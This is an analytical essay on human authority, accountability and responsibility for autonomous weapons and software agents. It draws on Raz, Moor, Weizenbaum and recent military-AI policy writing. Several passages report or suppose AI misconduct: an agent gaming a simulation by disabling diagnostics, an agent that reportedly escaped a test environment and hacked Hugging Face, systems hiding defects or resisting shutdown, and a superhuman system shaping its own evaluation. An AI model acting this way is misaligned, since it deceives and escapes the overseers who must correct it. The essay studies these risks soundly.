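# Human accountability in autonomous mission systems: the argument that responsibility, trust and legitimacy need human authority

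## The argument and the systems it concerns

An autonomous mission system is a machine or software agent that pursues an assigned goal over many steps and can act on the world without a person approving each step. Armed forces, shipping companies, space agencies and computing centres use such systems or are preparing to, sometimes for work in which a mistake can kill people or cause irreversible damage. As the systems improve, the people around them have less to do. The institutional argument, which is long-standing, holds that a person should keep authority over a mission even if the machine would carry it out better alone, because only a person can answer for what happens. This differs from the more familiar worry that machines make too many mistakes.

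### Three systems

An armed drone given a patrol area and a description of its targets can fly out, search, pick a vehicle that fits the description and strike it. An uncrewed ship can spend weeks at sea choosing its course and speed, giving way to other vessels and coping with a failing engine. In both cases people set the goal, and the machine makes the many smaller decisions the outcome depends on.

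A software agent can also be such a system. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes one whose task is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a shared scientific computer. The agent reads the error reports, changes the settings and submits the job again. It could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, or by switching off a diagnostic that had been showing that something was physically wrong. The scientists would then have an invalid result that looked sound. The example is useful because it raises the question of who is accountable without involving weapons or deaths.

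An incident in July 2026 showed how long such an agent can act without anyone's approval. DeBardeleben recounts that during an internal test at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each one, but people had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

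The point at which autonomy begins is disputed. The article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* separates automated systems, which follow repeatable rules on unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which interpret unstructured surroundings and choose under uncertainty. Many machines fall in between. The US Air Force's Global Hawk drone is highly automated, but it uses autonomy, at a low level, only when it loses contact with its operators and has to land itself at an emergency airfield. The terminology is even less settled for weapons. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A definition based on approval avoids some of this dispute because it depends only on whether the machine can take its next step without a person's consent.

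### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a person approves each action. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* gives the example of Russia's Marker, a ground robot that navigates and follows targets by itself but needs a human to approve or initiate an attack. A human is on the loop when a person supervises the running system and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody approves the system's actions or supervises it once it is running. These terms describe how a machine is used as much as what kind of machine it is, and the same drone could operate in all three ways at different times.

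Even when humans are described as "out of the loop", somebody has usually made a decision. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) set out five levels of autonomy and trace how the human role changes at each. At the middle level, a person oversees the system and can intervene. One level up, people exercise their authority earlier, when they design the system and decide to authorise it. At the top level, nobody oversees the system at the moment of execution. On their account, human judgment moves to an earlier point, and deliberation at the moment of action is lost.

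Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, argues from a similar observation that policy should define appropriate human judgment across the whole process of an engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do after switching on a lethal autonomous weapon. If that is right, a person can be out of the loop when the weapon fires and still have exercised authority over the mission. Much of the disagreement is about whether that earlier exercise of authority is enough.

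### Five terms

Authority is the recognised right to decide a matter for others. Responsibility for an act means properly bearing the credit or blame for it and its results. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Legitimacy gives a decision a rightful claim on the people subject to it. Trust is relying on another party and expecting it to honour an obligation.

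A ferry captain shows how authority, responsibility, accountability, legitimacy and trust fit together. The company and the law give the captain authority over the vessel. Because the captain decides, a collision caused by bad seamanship is the captain's responsibility. Accountability means that an inquiry can summon the captain, hear the explanation and take away the licence. In an emergency, passengers have reason to obey orders they dislike, partly because this arrangement makes the orders legitimate. It also lets people who have never met the captain board with trust, rather than just hope that the ferry will stay afloat. Replacing the captain with a machine that steers better may well make the ferry safer, but it is harder to tell what would happen to responsibility, accountability, legitimacy and trust.

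Some writers build the links into their definitions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimacy as "the basis on which authority can be justified and held to account". Anyone who accepts that definition has already agreed that a decision for which nobody is accountable cannot be legitimate, and is partway to the conclusion of the institutional argument. A critic is therefore entitled to object to the definition itself.

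### The institutional argument

Its steps are these:

1. Some missions exercise power over people or risk grave, irreversible harm.
2. Decisions in such missions are acceptable only if someone can answer for them.
3. Machines cannot answer in that sense.
4. Better performance does not supply what is missing.
5. So a person must hold the authority over such missions.

The argument's first step limits it to systems that exercise power over people, so it does not apply to a program that summarises log files. The demand that someone must answer for what a system does is a moral premise, and no experiment will settle it. A person who cares only about how many people get hurt will reject it, because if the machine hurts fewer people, they will see the lack of anyone to answer as at most a regrettable side effect.

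Whether a machine can answer for its actions depends on what "answer" means. In one sense it can do so rather well because, as Engin and colleagues point out, people can log its outputs, inspect its decision logic and audit its performance. But accountability in their sense also requires an agent or institution that bears responsibility for the use of authority and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. DeBardeleben notes that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, and that prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it after an accident, but that repairs the system rather than punishing it. DeBardeleben allows that penalties might have some effect on a future system that came to care about its own continued operation, but warns that such a system might hide its defects or resist shutdown. Engin and colleagues hold that the obstacle goes deeper than present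 technology because authorisation is by its structure a relationship between humans.

The argument is distinctive because it does not depend on humans performing better than machines, so evidence that a machine makes fewer errors does not weaken it. Engin and colleagues require a human agent but expressly decline to claim that human judgment is superior, a debate they regard as unresolved. DeBardeleben also does not claim that humans are more reliable, accepting that they fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform many people.

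The argument is weakest where it infers that a person must have made a decision because a person must answer for it. This does not follow, since owners answer for their dogs and manufacturers answer for faulty brakes. The argument needs a further premise, that a person can properly answer only for what he or she had the authority to decide, and people who accept the earlier steps disagree about this one. DeBardeleben concludes that institutions should govern the agent through limits, records and independent review, and accepts approval of sensitive actions by either a human or an independent system. Engin and colleagues want a human to take part in the decision itself, at least for the class of governing decisions that they call the non-delegable core.

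### A night at an air base

In a hypothetical case, a commander at a military base authorises its air-defence system to fire on incoming drones for one night without further human approval. The commander has good reason to do so, because the system makes mistakes less often than human crews do. That night, the system destroys a medical flight and kills the people on board. No person chose that target. Human crews might have made the same mistake, and they would have made more mistakes than the system over many such nights.

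The institutional argument applies because the mission clearly risked grave and irreversible harm. The system cannot answer for the deaths, and a family that wants to know who will cannot learn that from the system's record, however good it is. According to the argument, a person should have held the authority. The commander can reply that a person did, because a person decided that evening what the system could shoot at and for how long. The dispute is therefore about whether a person has to decide on each shot or only on the limits for the night.

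### The argument from performance

A different argument for human control is that humans must decide because machines still have worse judgment. Ramos (2026) makes this argument well in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

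Ramos uses this to argue against letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier interprets the scene by inferring intent and weighing context. A computer compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes. Ramos does not expect more data or computing power to close the gap. But this argument depends on what machines can do, so it weakens as they get better at interpreting a street scene. It is also limited by terrain, since Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Conditions over the invented base are close to these. The performance argument offers little reason to object to the commander's order for the night, and the system's error rate would even count in the order's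 favour.

The story from 2009 is odd evidence for human judgment, because a well-trained human with every available input got it wrong. It better supports the institutional argument. Ramos remembers telling the commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility", and no targeting software could have taken responsibility in the same sense.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also argues from risk, making an operational case for Congress to require a minimum of human involvement by law. Heller (2023) answers arguments of this type by comparing autonomous weapons with actual soldiers. In Heller's view, critics of these weapons imagine a combatant who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. If real combatants fall short of that standard, a machine could be the better choice without meeting it.

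### The argument from dignity

Others object that a machine killing a human being is an affront to human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Camosy (2026), in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, holds that a civilisation with our principles cannot let robots alone decide who lives and who dies. Camosy also reports a rejoinder from 2024, when a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril asked where the moral high ground was in a landmine. The rejoinder has some force, because a mine also kills without anyone's judgment at the moment of death, and with far less discrimination. But it works best against people who accept mines, since others can consistently hold that both weapons are an affront.

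*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the moral significance lies in the change itself, in which a machine takes over a role in war that people had understood to rest on human judgment. The objection therefore does not depend on the premise that machines make decisions as humans do.

No improvement in accuracy weakens either the dignity argument or the institutional argument, and the two are easy to confuse. But one can apply without the other. If a general accepts full blame for a machine's killing and goes to prison for it, the institutional argument loses much of its force, while any affront to the dead person's dignity remains. The software agent that spoils a simulation affronts nobody's dignity, yet someone ought to answer for the wasted work. At the air base, the order covered drones, with no people in them, so the dignity argument gave no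 grounds for objecting to it until the medical flight appeared.

### Weizenbaum and an early reply

The idea that people should make some decisions, whatever machines can do, is at least half a century old. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. One of its scripts parodied a psychotherapist by turning the patient's remarks into questions. Some practising psychiatrists saw this script as a prototype for real therapy, and one group looked forward to a system that could handle several hundred patients an hour.

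Weizenbaum's alarm grew into a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, whose preface and introduction were reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976). One of its two major arguments is that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. Weizenbaum was already writing about "autonomous machines", which run for long periods on the basis of their own internal realities. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review, he wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He was also concerned with military uses, and wrote that the chief sponsor of one speech-recognition project saw it as a long step towards a "fully automated battlefield".

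Weizenbaum had already taken the step about performance in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but for different reasons. He granted that computers might reach correct decisions in a court or a clinic, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor (1979) quotes this passage in order to attack it in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* According to Just Tech's note on the book, Weizenbaum's underlying distinction is between deciding, which is a kind of computation, and choosing, which is the product of judgment and takes in emotions and other things that no one can calculate. Weizenbaum also feared that patients of a machine therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects, which is closer to the argument from dignity. Engin and colleagues name him as a predecessor but distinguish their argument from his. They read him as barring computers from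 certain decisions because computers lack compassion and wisdom, whereas their own claim concerns only who can be accountable.

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Moor held that evidence should settle whether a computer has the ability, and that whether people should give it the power depends on the consequences. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths, and accidents soared whenever people took back the wheel, he thought it would be morally better to remove the override. The only decision he permanently withheld from computers was what our basic goals and values should be.

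Yet Moor agreed that machines are neither legally nor morally responsible for their decisions. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. In his view, people therefore have a continuing duty to ask how competent the machine is and why they are using it, but they may still hand the decision over. A defender of the institutional argument has to explain what is still missing when people have met that duty, handed the decision over, and are ready to answer for doing so.

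## Authority: what delegation hands over and what it does not

When the commander of the invented air base lets the air-defence system fire without further approval, the system gains the power to shoot at drones until morning, but the commander stays in command. Delegation means giving another party the power to act within set limits while keeping the duty to oversee and the right to take the power back. People who believe they have delegated to a machine may not have done so in this sense.

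### The parts of a delegation

*Delegation Rights* (2026) sets three conditions for letting a software agent use a person's online accounts: the user can withdraw the permission, the agent does only what the user could already do and has authorised, and the user remains the party to the contract. If the user could not withdraw permission, the arrangement would start to look like giving the account away. Military orders are limited in the same way, so a commander who has no right to fire on crewed aircraft cannot give that right to a machine.

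*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, distinguishes ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a right to act that expires at a fixed time and that the owner can revoke sooner. At the air base, the commander remains responsible for the system after the permission to fire expires at dawn.

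Scope is probably where most delegations go wrong. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) separates full delegation, in which the agent acts without constraints, from grants that cover only some of the grantor's powers or hold only under stated conditions, such as within one region. In practice, people often don't specify the powers or the conditions. They give an instruction and the agent infers its authority from it, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls implicit delegation. Older automated systems had a fixed list of actions, but agents interpret vague requests and so have more discretion over how to carry them out, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out. If nobody told DeBardeleben's simulation agent whether changing the settings included switching off a diagnostic, it could switch one off and ruin the science without exceeding its authority.

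Permission is harder to withdraw when agents pass parts of a task to other agents. Digital credentials can guarantee that each hand-over narrows the permission. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation is still valid. That is sensible for a shared service, though it means that after one grantor revokes a permission, the agent can continue under someone else's.

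There is less agreement about whether the grantor keeps responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That makes sense between companies, since a contractor can take on responsibility and a court can enforce it. But if a machine cannot answer for anything, transferring responsibility to it leaves nobody responsible. It makes more sense to say that the grantor stays responsible, but for choosing the machine, setting its limits, watching it and stopping it, instead of judging each act. A grantor who can do none of these things has given up control of the work.

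### Permission and practical power

Having the right to stop a machine is different from being able to stop it. A request can have every approval and still fail because a component blocks it, and an action that nobody approved can happen by another route. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) separates the right to act from the ability to act by identifying, for a given action, the groups of independently controlled parties that could bring it about without a decision from anyone else. A group is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. The analysis has to include powers to update, repair and override the system, because these often provide a way around the official procedure.

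Suppose a bank requires two managers to approve a large payment, but one administrator can reset both managers' passwords. The administrator can then make the payment alone, despite the rule. Wu, Wang and Zhang call this practical power "execution authority" but add that it implies no legitimacy. In ordinary language it is not authority at all, since a thief with the right keys has it too. The distinction between what the rules allow and what someone can do needs no data and seems sound. However, Wu, Wang and Zhang work for a security company and apply their method to its own product, so their findings about that product deserve some caution.

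At the air base the commander can formally cancel the order at any time, but if jamming cuts the link, the commander cannot use that right until the link returns, and the system can fire without any further human decision. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describes a similar gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Oktenli counts an action as "taken without authority" if the system acts by default and finishes before a person can react. This is too broad, because a commander who knew that no veto would be possible and gave the order anyway did authorise what followed. The description fits a commander who gave the order on the assumption that somebody would be able to stop the system.

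Oktenli proposes reversing the default, so that before a high-stakes action the system would wait for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. A mechanism outside the AI model would check for authorisation at the point of action, so an enemy who had deceived the model could not use it to bypass the check. The system could gather sensor data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. In Wu, Wang and Zhang's terms, every group able to cause that strike would then include a human.

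### Limits set in advance

Waiting for approval is a handicap when the link is down or targets arrive faster than people can look at them. The alternative is standing authorisation, in which a person sets limits beforehand and the machine acts within them. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Michael Carey of the American Society for AI, proposes a detailed version of this.

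Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front in which movement is close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link to the drone, and the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from the target. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Carey calls approving an attack in a few seconds "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables avoid the jamming, so human approval remains possible in places, but Carey thinks it cannot be the main safeguard.

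The proposal moves the human decision to a point where someone has time to make it. Part of that decision is choosing a program, which sets the classes of target a system may attack, the rules it applies and its level of autonomy. Commanders of warships with the Aegis combat system already choose among sets of instructions instead of approving every interception. This is not enough for attack drones, because a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground on one flight, and no single program suits all three. Changing the program in mid-flight requires a communications link, which jamming can cut.

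So commanders would also divide a map of the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk classification, a ceiling on autonomy and a time window. Every system would carry certified ratings for how reliably it can execute each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a system with the right rating could attack a defined class of targets by itself during the time window. In a cell with a hospital, the ceiling would be lower. Only systems with higher ratings could choose targets there, and a person would have to control the other systems directly.

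The crew loads the map before launch, and the drone follows it using inertial navigation and an onboard clock, which both keep working under jamming. Inertial navigation drifts, but engineers can measure the drift, and a system whose position uncertainty is too large for a given cell should not be certified to operate autonomously there. When the designation's time window closes, the drone falls back to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Armies have long used kill boxes and no-fire areas, which also restrict the use of weapons according to a commander's judgment about a place and a time.

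Carey and Oktenli agree that a machine should default to restraint when its permission runs out. But Carey's scheme would let a system with a high enough rating choose a target near the hospital with no person involved, while Oktenli would have the system abort unless a person approved the strike.

### Who decided what

Suppose a cell is open from midnight to 4 a.m. for attacks on armoured vehicles. At 2 a.m. a drone classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle and destroys it, killing the farmer.

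The commander decided that the area was low-risk and that systems with a certain rating could attack armoured vehicles there unaided for a set period. Intelligence staff had judged that no civilians were in the area. Whoever certified the drone had decided that it could tell armoured vehicles from other things well enough. The drone classified an object as an armoured vehicle and attacked it. No person decided to attack that particular vehicle or to kill the farmer.

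Carey argues that investigators could still establish whether the staff had classified the cell correctly, whether the certification was honest, and whether the needs of the operation justified the designation. Each question leads to an identifiable person and a record, though that person may not be to blame. The commander made a real decision and seems to have held authority over the mission. But if a soldier in a platoon working under the same limits had mistaken the tractor for an armoured vehicle, that soldier could answer for the mistake, alongside the officer who set the limits. With the drone, the identification is the only judgment in the sequence that no person made.

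One weakness of the proposal is the number of cells a commander may have to review. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by machines, as long as humans keep the decisions about programs and designations. But a commander who receives four hundred drafted cells every hour will sign them without real review, much as the overloaded operator signs targets. As Carey answers, commanders can avoid this by making the cells as coarse as human review requires, which they cannot do with individual attacks. But a coarse cell lumps the farm together with the empty field beside it. The commander must then either ban autonomous attacks in both places, which reduces military effectiveness, or allow them in both, which leads to more civilian deaths.

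### Why not obey the better judge?

In all these arrangements, authority starts with people and passes to the machine. But if the machine's judgment is better than the commander's, perhaps authority should start with the machine, and the commander should obey it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known theory of how this could be true. In *The Problem of Authority*, he treats the central problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer is that authorities are there to serve the people under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes his "normal justification thesis", under which the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

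*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) describes a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot carry out the resuscitation but can tell you how. You already have a duty to try to save the passenger, and following the doctor is the best way to do it, so you ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. For Raz, such a directive replaces your own weighing of the matter rather than adding one more consideration to it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) compares this to a court, where the judge has already weighed the opposing reasons and the verdict stands in their place. If you reconsidered each of the doctor's instructions on its merits, you would lose most of the benefit of having a doctor there.

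With the air-defence system in the doctor's place, the argument runs:

1. The commander already has reasons to protect the base and to spare aircraft that are no threat to it.
2. The system judges better than the commander which aircraft are threats.
3. So the commander would act better on those reasons by treating the system's judgments as binding.
4. On this matter it is more important to get the answer right than for the commander to decide personally.
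5. The commander is able to know that all this is so.
6. Therefore the system has authority over the commander.

The fourth premise is Raz's independence condition, and the fifth is the knowability requirement that Placani examines. Nothing on the list obviously requires the authority to be human. This threatens the institutional argument more seriously than any error rate does, because that argument treats authority and performance as separate, while Raz's account would explain authority largely by performance.

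This conclusion is limited, however, because Raz's thesis concerns the power to impose duties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the liberty to coerce people. If the system radios a pilot to turn back, and the pilot would do well to comply, it may have authority over the pilot. But the people on the medical flight received no instruction they could have followed, and the thesis gives the system no licence to kill them. Even if all five premises are true, the commander acquires a duty to accept the system's identification of what is in the sky, but permission to fire must still come from human sources, namely the law of war and the commander whose weapon it is.

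The commander does not have to obey blindly, either. Critics of Raz object that it is irrational to ignore the facts of the case at hand. Raz replied that people should override a directive only in clear cases. A crew member who can see a red cross on the fuselage has a clear case, unlike one who only has a different hunch. Moor's argument for sometimes removing the override depends on crews acting on such hunches. If crews could be trusted to intervene only in clear cases, they could keep the override.

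Some philosophers doubt that better results create authority, even among humans. Stephen Darwall imagines a client who would do better by following a financial adviser's every instruction, but who is not accountable to the adviser for ignoring one. Raz replied that a duty to comply need not be owed to the person giving the directive. Thomas Christiano's example is harder for Raz's theory to accommodate. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will do it worse than anyone else they could find. He best acts on his own reasons by following their orders, so by Raz's thesis the Nazis seem to have authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair the theory by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. A machine might well fail that test, for much the same reason as in the institutional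 argument. But Adams's requirement is an addition to Raz's theory, and Raz's defenders can reject it.

### Deciding for oneself

Raz's theory already includes a reply, the independence condition. Even if a team of government psychologists could direct a man to better friends than he would choose, it would still be better for him to choose his own.

This reply has little force when lives are at stake. It appeals to a person's interest in running their own life, but the helper on the plane's interest in working out resuscitation unaided counts for little against the passenger's survival. A gunner's interest in personally deciding whom to shoot counts for no more. Placani objects that people may have no way to compare the value of acting rightly with the value of deciding for themselves. That is plausible for a choice of career, but much less so when deciding for yourself would result in a stranger's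 death.

The condition is stronger for larger questions, such as whether a country should fight at all and what it should be willing to lose. People value governing themselves partly because they get to make those choices, even if they make them badly. Moor's one permanent exception, for basic goals and values, covers about the same questions.

### What makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund argues that it is a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge because they know best. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that a doctor's right to perform procedures on us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise.

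This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from accuracy to authority, but it does not defeat Raz's. Estlund wrote for Cato Unbound (2006) that the inference lacks a principle tying expertise to authority, and Raz's normal justification thesis is a candidate for that principle. In a follow-up post, *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund said that his question was not rhetorical and that it can have a satisfactory answer. His further objection is that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people may doubt that the supposed experts are experts. How much room there is for doubt depends on the subject. There may be very little if a system has an open record of telling drones from other aircraft, but there will be plenty if it decides how many soldiers to risk to spare one civilian.

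The question also applies to humans. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a reply to Estlund from Jason Brennan, who thinks that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. Brennan replies that one can object to incompetent people holding power over others without claiming that experts are entitled to it. If human crews shot down twice as many medical flights as the machine, the people on board could fairly ask what made the crews boss, and "they are human" would be a weak answer. The crews would have to point to the office they hold and to whoever gave it to them.

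Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that expertise is the proper basis for filling a position whose authority comes from somewhere else. He rejects the first claim as a basis for political rule, without denying that experts exist. Following an expert makes up for my own unreliability only if I am better at picking out the expert than at judging the matter itself. With shoemakers and doctors I usually am, since I can tell whether a shoe fits without being able to make one. But I can check somebody's record on moral questions only against my own moral views, so people whose views differ will settle on different experts.

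A decision to fire involves both kinds of question. People with different values can agree on how well the system tells a drone from a medical flight, because wreckage can show which one it hit. Wreckage can't settle whether the military gain was worth the danger to people on the ground. Raz's argument could therefore justify giving a machine authority over the identification while leaving the weighing of lives to people. Carey's map comes close to this arrangement. Carey holds that proportionality depends largely on where civilians are and what a strike there would risk, and the commander judges this when classifying the cell. The onboard system then only has to recognise the target, at least as long as conditions in the cell haven't changed since the staff drew it.

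Viehoff also denies that expertise gives anyone a claim to office, but he allows the designers of institutions to consider expertise when they decide how to fill an office. That may be the best account of what superior judgment is worth in a machine. A good record is a strong reason to give the system the job, but any authority that goes with the job comes from the people who assigned it.

### Equality

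Democratic theorists object to rule by superior judgment even when the judgment is sound. Citizens who disagree about how to live together can still treat one another as equals by deciding through a process that gives each an equal say. Anyone who sets the result aside because they know better claims a right to overrule everyone else. A machine that overruled a legislature would violate the same equality, even if its policy were wise.

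The objection is powerful against machine government but has little bearing on air defence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, only the democratic assembly has this intrinsic authority, while the executive and the courts are instruments for carrying out and limiting its decisions. An air-defence battery belongs to the executive. If a legislature openly debates and votes to let a machine operate the battery, it is hard to see which citizen it has treated as an inferior. Foreign civilians under the flight path have no vote whether a person or a machine operates it. Equality is a reason for people to set the terms of a mission and be able to change them, but it does not determine whether a person or a machine should fire.

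### When nobody can check

All of this assumes that people can tell that the machine is better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a case where the gap in ability is too large for them to tell. A hypothetical system is far more capable than any human institution and holds a limited constitutional role that people must renew at intervals and can formally revoke.

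Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to legitimacy for such a system, because citizens would only need to assess its record, not follow its reasoning. But the system's actions might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also foresee and shape the measures people used to judge it. The argument for obeying the system would then fail at its fifth premise, that people can know the system judges better, when its second premise, that the system does judge better, was most true.

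If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governors, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Under a vastly superior system, transparency, questioning and sanctions would all depend on people's ability to evaluate what the system does, so losing that ability would weaken all three safeguards at once.

Rost recognises the objection that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to condemn a superhuman governor, and replies that the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions. Central banks do well on accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human arrangements, but not that they are the right ones for a governor that is not human, and it will not persuade somebody who cares only about outcomes. Also, not every large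 gap in ability causes the problem Rost describes. A chess engine is far better than any human player, but a child can still see who won. Much depends on whether people can count the results, and in this respect air defence is closer to chess than to running an economy.

Rost's account of how limits weaken over time also applies to much simpler machines. A legislature sees good results in one area and lawfully hands over another. In a crisis the system acts beyond its mandate, and people approve the action afterwards because it worked. The right to revoke the system's authority remains, but it is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. An air force that has left its defences to a machine for twenty years can still order it switched off, but a commander is unlikely to give that order if there are no longer crews who could defend the base by hand.

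## Responsibility: who can be blamed when a machine chose the act

A commander can hold authority over a mission and still not deserve blame for a death in it. For example, a drone might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kill a farmer. The officer who cleared the area for attack may have read the intelligence carefully and had no reason to expect a farmer there at 2 a.m. If the people who certified the drone were careful too, it is hard to name anyone who did wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine has caused a harm and no person meets the conditions for blame.

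The usual conditions for responsibility are control and knowledge. *The responsibility gap*, Matthias's 2004 article on machines that learn, combines them by holding a person responsible for an action only if he or she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives on the basis of those facts. But ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who never checks the mirror cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't see the cyclist, because he should have looked. Much of the dispute about machines concerns what their makers and users should have looked for.

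### Two strikes

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut to find and attack targets with no link to an operator. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist two years later. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes his summary of how they worked: "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

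The story depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. He says his present company took no part in the test but that he knows of it first-hand, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the story and is unlikely to, since Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such systems.

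The other case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by the New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that hit the city was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it navigated by and the code showing what kinds of target it could recognise. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).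 However, the experts and officials who examined the wreckage were mostly from one side of the war, and the newspaper's photographs show similar drones, not the one that killed the three people.

The operators had directed the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to pick its final target there, probably a propane tank. But The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. If that is right, these people died because somebody sent explosives towards a petrol station in a city and the drone steered badly, not because of the target the machine chose.

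### Machines that learn

Matthias argues that responsibility followed a workable rule before machines could learn. The operator was responsible while a machine worked as its maker had specified, and the maker was responsible when it did not. The manual set out what the machine would do, which in effect handed control to the operator. The same rule applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. If you burn your house down with one, you are at fault, but if it explodes, the maker is. Sometimes nobody is to blame. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, society bears the cost.

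Matthias's argument is that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does there.
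5. Society will not give such machines up.
6. So there will be harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a set of lifts that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake is not a defect in the ordinary sense.

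The weak step is from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it", as another of Matthias's own examples shows. The designers of a program that looks for lung cancer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would tell some healthy people they were ill. They could not predict which people, but they knew there would be some, and they chose that error over the alternative. They had plenty of control over that choice, which is what mattered. If they are not to blame, it is only because the choice was reasonable.

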